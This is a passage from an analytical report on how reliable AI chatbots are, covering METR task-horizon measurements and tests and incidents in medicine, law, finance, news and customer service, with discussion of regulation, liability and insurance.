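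The 12-hour figure has a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that measuring them is becoming more difficult. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so an 80% horizon in that range could change a lot with hardly any change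 in the success rate.

Zhao shows that the shape of METR's curve can't establish that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task, as some analysts had inferred. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 1%. The average risk in the first hour is about 25%. After five hours, nearly all the runs still going are on the safer tasks, so the average risk is under 3%, although no task has become safer. Any mixture of easy and hard tasks should produce a falling average.

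Repeated runs help test whether a model's risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, completing a two-hour task twice in a row is exactly as hard as completing a similar four-hour task once. In METR's data, Zhao found that most of the leading models succeeded twice on a task more often than they succeeded once on a task twice as long, as if the second half of a long task were harder than the first. No valid version of the analysis showed the opposite. But when Zhao kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people, none of the ten leading models in the newer dataset showed the effect clearly.

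This comparison assumes that the first half of a long task is as easy as a short task, and Zhao tested that with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got every step right in 697 of 800 runs on 24-step chains. When the same chains continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in only 573 runs. The largest part of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a bigger effect on longer chains. So a long task can be harder from the start, and final results alone don't show whether failures come from that or from a risk that grows along the way. Both models are small and the tasks were only arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be different for larger models or office work.

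APIFlow-Bench, by contrast, found that GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks than its success rate on single tasks would predict. It completed about 95% of single tasks, so if failures were independent, it should complete 20 in a row about 35% of the time. It completed 73% of the 20-part tasks. Wan and colleagues give two reasons. They marked long tasks only on the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, which made success easier. Also, a model that copes with the early parts of one of these simulated systems tends to cope with the later parts too. Multiplying success rates step by step is therefore too pessimistic for some kinds of work, though lenient marking accounts for part of the 73%.

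To settle the question about long tasks, testers would need to record at fixed points whether an agent is still on course, and to run the same task in a short and a long version. METR already runs each task six times, so the progress checks should be fairly easy to add.

Testers could check whether models are becoming more dependable by running each new generation on the same tasks, accepting only one answer per run, and reporting how many tasks it completes always, sometimes and never. If the "sometimes" group shrinks while the "always" group grows, reliability is catching up with ability. Showing that an agent is reliable enough for high-stakes use would take far more runs than anyone has published. An agent that succeeds 20 times out of 20 on a task could still have a failure rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand runs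 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000.

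## Chatbots in medicine

Researchers have probably tested chatbots more in medicine than in any other high-stakes field. They have studied how good a model's advice is when it is given the whole case, what happens when patients ask for advice themselves, and whether clinicians do better with a model's help. The best models now do well when given the whole case, but that has been a poor guide to how patients and clinicians fare when they use them.

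### Advice on complete cases

Leading models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but exam questions are tidier than real ones. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, with details changed to keep patients anonymous. Each case lists about 42 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the potential harm as severe.

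In one case, a doctor asked whether a patient, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma, could continue taking an immunotherapy drug after reacting badly to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grading program found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a cautious second attempt, with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction, as reasonable and got a worse grade.

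The latest version of the paper, from 2026, covers 20 general models and four specialised tools that retrieve medical literature before they answer. Following a system's advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The specialised tools had the lowest rates, though Wu and colleagues also cite a comparison in which general models beat specialised tools on other medical benchmarks. An earlier version of the test gave higher figures. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* lists 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.5 for GPT-5 and 40.1 for GPT-4o mini. The two versions are not directly comparable, so the drop is only weak evidence of progress.

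More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a filter for false claims can't fix. Readers can't easily spot omissions either, because an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

These percentages do not measure harm to patients. The grading program often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. On the other hand, requiring all three physicians to agree probably left some severe errors uncounted.

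Each case also had ten variants with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an extra item in the patient's history. Every model did worse on the variants, though the specialised tools' scores fell less. Having one model review another's answer sometimes helped if the final reviewer was a strong model. Scores rose by 2.6 points more when a model reviewed a different model's answer than when it reviewed its own, so models from different companies seem to share only some of their medical errors.

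The results started a commercial dispute. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that an assistant from Doximity, a professional network for physicians, came first, and that the head of its rival OpenEvidence objected to letting systems "ask for 're-tests.'" Wu and colleagues say that one company asked for a repeat because it was updating its system, and they show both results. The ranking probably matters little, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four specialised tools.

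### Advice on how urgently to seek care

A patient who asks a chatbot about symptoms often needs to know whether to go to hospital now, see a doctor this week or stay at home. Doctors call this decision triage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for consumers, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that its advice was not urgent enough.

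That figure comes from 64 responses to just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate would be 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

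The asthma result does point to a specific weakness in recognising an emergency from the way an illness is developing. The model identified the build-up of carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early sign of failing breathing, but then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes the test for being too much like an exam. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. In a normal reply, it might have advised seeing a doctor that day and going to hospital if the inhaler stopped working, which no single letter can express. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this limit. But the format doesn't fully explain the asthma result, because the model also gave reasons for treating the attack as less than an emergency.

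Nor does it explain why a banner with a link to a crisis line appeared inconsistently in responses to suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same description included normal laboratory results. It appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, and less reliably for people who had a method in mind than for one who did not.

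Newer models did better on a different set of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, and even 8% is high for cases in which a delay could be fatal.

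People also make many triage errors. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians for 53% of about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76% and Grok 3 for 47%. The physicians' judgement was the standard, so the comparison can't show how often they were wrong.

A chatbot's stated confidence may not help a patient decide whether to trust its advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in almost 96% of all responses, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency.

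### Answers on disputed health topics

News reports in April 2026 said that half of chatbots' health answers were problematic, based on an audit in *BMJ Open* by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) gives the shares as 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. In the audit, five chatbots each answered ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

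The audit covered topics where misinformation is common and used prompts designed to push the models towards bad advice, as Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains. The audit therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary health questions get bad answers. The models were also old. Tiller's team ran the test in February 2025 and, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, used ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022.

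Two small tests of later models had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* put 11 questions about a wrist injury to four chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers contained inaccurate or misleading information, but none was potentially harmful, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested chatbots on a skin condition and found much worse problems with their references. Between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

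### What happens when patients do the asking

All these tests give the model a well-written question. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem. This is the experiment in which accuracy fell from 95% to under 35%. The team, based mainly at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge.

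People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group, and most people in both groups chose wrongly. Only about a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, which implies that about 45% of them succeeded.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
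| Model talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | about a third or less | about a third or less | about a third or less |

The first drop happened because the models often didn't get the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. Only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. A doctor would ask about missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

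The second drop was larger. In about half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant didn't include one in the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. When asked to explain their choice, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

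The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or might panic. The models are also old, as the data were collected between August and October 2024. A newer model might ask more questions, which would reduce the first drop, or give one clear recommendation, which would reduce the second. It might also give better advice on what to do, since the old models chose the right action only 56% of the time even when given the full scenario. But a developer can't assume these gains without testing the model with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results did not reliably predict which scenarios real people found difficult.

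### What happens when clinicians use them

Clinicians know which facts matter and can recognise some bad advice, so they should get more from a chatbot. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, ran the largest test of this among the studies here. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship but are not doctors. Penda's first chatbot waited for clinicians to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Its replacement, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the program checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on, but can then ignore it.

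*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The paper's figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and treatment errors in about 55%, so there was much room for improvement. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts, since the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

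However, the reviewers judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes could lower the error count without changing the care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could explain the difference. Most of the researchers also worked for Penda or OpenAI, which gave them an interest in the result.

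A largely separate team, including three of Penda's staff, then ran a randomised trial of the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that the tool helps patients, though it doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

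Expert reviewers found that notes, diagnoses and treatment plans improved, which fits the earlier study. Patients' health did not clearly improve, which fits the worry about that study, though this is partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that detecting a modest effect on rare outcomes such as death might take more than 100,000 patients, and quotes one of the trial's leaders calling the result "reassuring but also sobering". The tool costs about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth paying for.

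The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of the cases. Clinicians in this trial passed up good advice more often than they accepted the chatbot's errors, which is a risk people worry about.

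American physicians did much the same in a randomised study by Wu and colleagues. In it, 101 physicians wrote plans for six NOHARM cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The score combined precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the share of the necessary actions that it included, and gave more weight to actions with serious consequences:

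score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 72%. Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many of the models alone. On average, the physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with GPT-5.4 per case, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than GPT-5.4.

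This is good evidence that physicians and models identify different things, but weaker evidence that models manage patients better than physicians do. Long, complete plans score higher, and models write them easily, while a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious, even when the instructions ask for a complete answer. The physicians were also generalists, answering questions that other generalists had sent to specialists.

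Hospitals are already adopting chatbots, although the results so far are unclear. Lazarus reports that Doximity has contracts for its assistant with more than 150 health systems. Doximity has physicians check the assistant's output against the sources it cites. That should catch claims the sources don't support, but it may not catch recommendations the assistant leaves out, because they have no citations to check.

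### When the alternative is no doctor

The best argument for medical chatbots is that many people can't see a doctor soon enough, or at all. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A chatbot that makes mistakes could still be much better than nothing. NOHARM seems to support this. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of its cases, more than following the advice of any model tested.

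But doing nothing was bound to score badly in NOHARM, because its cases were ones that a doctor had thought worth asking a specialist about. For many everyday worries, doing nothing is the right choice. The man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide would have been better off without any advice. NOHARM also assumes that someone carries out the plan. A person with no doctor may be unable to get the blood test or prescription that the chatbot recommends.

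The Oxford trial is closer to someone deciding at home. The alternative to a chatbot there was a web search and common sense, which did at least as well. Its participants had good internet access and could call an ambulance. None of these trials tested whether people without these would gain more from a chatbot or find it even harder to act on the advice.

In poorer countries, access to care is only part of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. For these patients, the relevant comparison is between a clinician with a chatbot and the same clinician without one, which the Kenyan trial measured. Its results suggest that a supervised tool is safe enough to keep testing, but they don't support replacing the clinician, because the trial never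 let the model act alone.

### What regulators require

American rules for clinicians' tools depend heavily on human review. Lazarus reports that in January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, loosened its rules for AI tools that support clinical decisions, as long as doctors can independently check the reasoning. States, by contrast, tightened their rules, passing more than a dozen laws on AI in healthcare in 2026. Most require a person to approve any AI-assisted decision before it reaches a patient. Courts have not settled whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company is liable when the advice is wrong.

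Both approaches assume that the reviewer will notice mistakes. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning may well catch a dangerous drug, but may not notice that a test is missing from it. Requiring doctors to write their own plan before seeing the model's might work better, because each plan would be more likely to fill gaps in the other, but it would save less time.

Requiring a doctor's approval does not protect someone who asks a consumer chatbot at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such products may need safety evaluation before they go on sale, as medical devices do, and Bean and colleagues want developers to test them with real users first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health before any independent evaluation, initially excluding the EU, Switzerland and the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

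## Chatbots in law, finance, news and customer service

The opposing side in a court case has a reason to look for false statements in a filing. Medical advice from a chatbot at home gets no such check, and savers, news readers and airline customers usually have to find mistakes themselves.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of similar incidents around the world since April 2025. It had 206 entries when NPR (2025) reported on it that July. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

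Most of these filings came from people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. In the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected cases, 64% of the 100 entries concern people without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers.

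Penalties are usually modest. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, but these figures combine fines and opponents' legal fees. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite citing invented cases because they are right on the merits.

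Several courts have treated the lawyer's response to an error as seriously as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

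### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted, so the error rate can't be calculated. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while the share citing invented cases fell by a third, the number citing them would still rise by a third. The count of errors is also incomplete, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only cases where a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. It therefore misses every invented citation that nobody noticed.

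The same problem makes the recent decline hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models, and he may be right. But the database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions must date from before the fourth quarter. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise as he finds more. Judges may also write less about invented cases as such cases become familiar.

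*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references. A similar audit of court filings would show whether the decline is real.

A tool that only checks whether a cited case exists would still miss subtler errors. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The tool would also miss real cases that don't support the argument, which were the more common fault in the Colombian law test.

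### Tests of legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted retrieval as the solution to invented cases. In 2023 LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested its tool and two from Thomson Reuters, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those rates were much lower than the 58% to 82% that an earlier study found for general chatbots on legal questions, according to Stanford HAI. People still quote the 17% to 33% range, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* does, but it describes products from 2024.

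A later test shows that the human answers used for marking can also be wrong. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared tools that survey state statutes, using answers compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool scored 58%, Lexis's 64%, a standard retrieval system 70%, and a custom tool called STARA 83%. Many of STARA's apparent errors were provisions the lawyers had missed, and correcting for those raised its score to 92%. The same omissions may have lowered the commercial tools' scores.

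Lawyers also make mistakes, so a fair test of chatbots should include them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialised products on 200 American legal research questions supplied by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The four products scored between 74% and 78%, while the lawyers, working without generative AI, scored 69%.

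The lawyers' shorter answers often left out something the marking scheme required, which lowered their scores. But fewer of their answers scored zero, so complete failures seem to have been rarer. They also did better on four of the ten types of question. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the products were not a random sample. Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 75% of questions, and lost by an average of nine points where the lawyers did better. Those figures would imply an overall lead of about 21 points, far more than the actual lead of five to nine, so the margins are hard to interpret.

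Chatbots did much worse on a stricter test. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 413 questions written by practising attorneys, along with tools for searching the web and court decisions. An answer passed only if it met every requirement, of which there were nine on average, and every source it cited passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions with the search tools and 8.7% without them.

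Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% with partial credit. If it had an independent 85.4% chance of meeting each of nine requirements on a question, it would have passed only about 24% of the time. It passed more often than that, so its mistakes cluster in some questions. Drozdov and colleagues found that the average pass rate across all models was 44% in health law and 15% in family law, and that it was lower on questions where authorities conflicted.

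The failures were often serious. The models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. In a further 4.3% of runs, they met every requirement but gave a bad source. No lawyers took this test, and their short answers might also often fail under the same rule. The newest models tested date from June 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

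### What the 57% figure for financial questions means

In September 2026, news reports said that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. Professional Adviser, for example, ran the headline *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, which sells AI tools to financial advice firms and so has an interest in showing that consumers shouldn't rely on general chatbots.

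Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, on subjects such as pensions, mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax. Randall (2026) explains in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. An answer with nine of ten required points failed, just like one that was completely wrong. The 57% failure rate is the average for the 17 models that were still current.

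| Type of failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Relied on outdated guidance | 2.3% | 1% |
| Other failures | 36.1% | 21% |

The headline is misleading because more than half of the failures were omissions, and only about one answer in 30 invented a rule. Omissions can still be expensive. Someone who gets accurate advice about a pension but isn't told about the deadline may lose as much as someone who is told the wrong rule.

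Results varied with the difficulty of the question and the model used. Models passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules and needed precise figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, and people who can't afford an adviser are probably more likely to use the free ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% on hard questions.

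The consumer organisation Which? found similar weaknesses in a smaller test of five free chatbots. Its experts marked answers to 15 common questions, and average accuracy marks ranged from 58% to 67%. ChatGPT invented a savings product and sent people to a pensions service that no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Google reasonably objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample.

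Chatbots can also miss a mistake in the question. Laughlin, also at Which?, asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure.

Professional analysts have more ways to check an answer, but they still need to check because the models are not dependable enough. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 69%, on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of research tasks that financial analysts do.

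### News summaries

The largest test of chatbots on news found at least one significant problem in 45% of their answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published it with the BBC in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In 31% of the answers they found significant problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and in 20% they found significant problems with accuracy. Some answers had both.

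The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that were false. In one false answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, and the other three products did much better. The judges worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, which may have made them strict, but they were also well placed to recognise a misquoted article.

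Sourcing errors matter because links are the main way a reader could check a summary. They can also harm a broadcaster when a chatbot attributes to it a claim it never made. Most readers who get the gist from a summary probably won't open the article, so they won't discover the error.

### Customer service and official advice

Customers have even more reason to trust a chatbot on an organisation's own website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

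Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the right policy on its website. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to trust one page more than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

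The ruling does not bind other courts. The chatbot was probably not built on a modern language model, because the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the software works, and it would apply at least as well to a generative chatbot whose replies the company cannot list in advance.

New York City's chatbot gave advice that could have led people to break the law. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's technology, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. The city kept it online with stronger warnings, and Mayor Eric Adams defended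 it as a pilot. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down, citing its cost.

A general warning does little to help a restaurant owner who doesn't know the law. An owner who follows the bad advice on tips may owe staff back pay as well as a fine.

Companies usually judge customer-service chatbots by how many conversations end without a person stepping in. Intercom, which sells one called Fin, said in late 2025 that it resolved about two thirds of conversations on average. But Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so Moffatt's conversation would have counted. A better measure would also include later complaints and refunds.

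### Professional work without a proper check

Paying a professional firm does not guarantee that someone has checked the work. In 2025 the Australian government published a review by Deloitte of a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The government had paid about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the references credited a colleague with a book he knew did not exist. He found more invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

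Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Even if so, readers had less reason to trust the findings once they knew that some of the evidence cited for them didn't exist. In *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of hallucinations*, Hale (2026) describes similar problems at another large firm.

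### Which errors come to light

The same few conditions explain much of the difference between these fields.

| Error | Can the reader see it? | Who has a reason to check? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case in a court filing | Yes, by looking it up | The opponent and the judge | Usually, at some cost |
| Real case that does not support the argument | Only by reading it | The opponent and the judge | Usually, until the court relies on it |
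| Missing deadline in a pension answer | Rarely | The saver | Often not, once the deadline passes |
| Wrong source in a news summary | Only by opening the source | The reader | Rarely, because readers don't see a correction |
| False promise of a refund | Not until the customer claims it | Nobody before the reply goes out | Yes, if the company pays |

Chatbots' record in law probably looks worse, compared with other fields, than it is. Opposing parties search for mistakes, and judges describe them in public decisions that Charlotin can count. No one keeps a comparable list of savers who missed a deadline because a chatbot didn't mention it, and many of them may never learn why they lost money.

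### Who pays for errors

Courts have mostly held people and companies responsible for the output of the chatbots they use. An American lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, no matter which tool produced them. Vaquill cites an appeals court that applied this rule to a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers. Air Canada lost its case on similar grounds.

Developers have been harder to hold liable. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown any loss. The result might be different if a user believed such a claim and acted on it.

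Developers' terms also shift risk towards users. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional, though ChatGPT could still discuss both subjects. OpenAI's consumer terms warned against treating its answers as a substitute for professional advice and, in many countries, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or a year's payments. OpenAI and Microsoft told Which? that their chatbots do not replace professional financial advice. A British review commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority considered whether consumers should be able to claim compensation from AI firms for inaccurate advice, which they can't yet do.

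Some insurers are withdrawing cover for businesses' losses from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

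Shared errors make this risk unusually difficult to insure. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a costly chatbot error in a year. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. If all the businesses rely on one model and its errors affect them all at once, the insurer gets no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The average is the same, but the insurer has to keep far more money in reserve and charge higher premiums as a result.

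## What consumers use chatbots for

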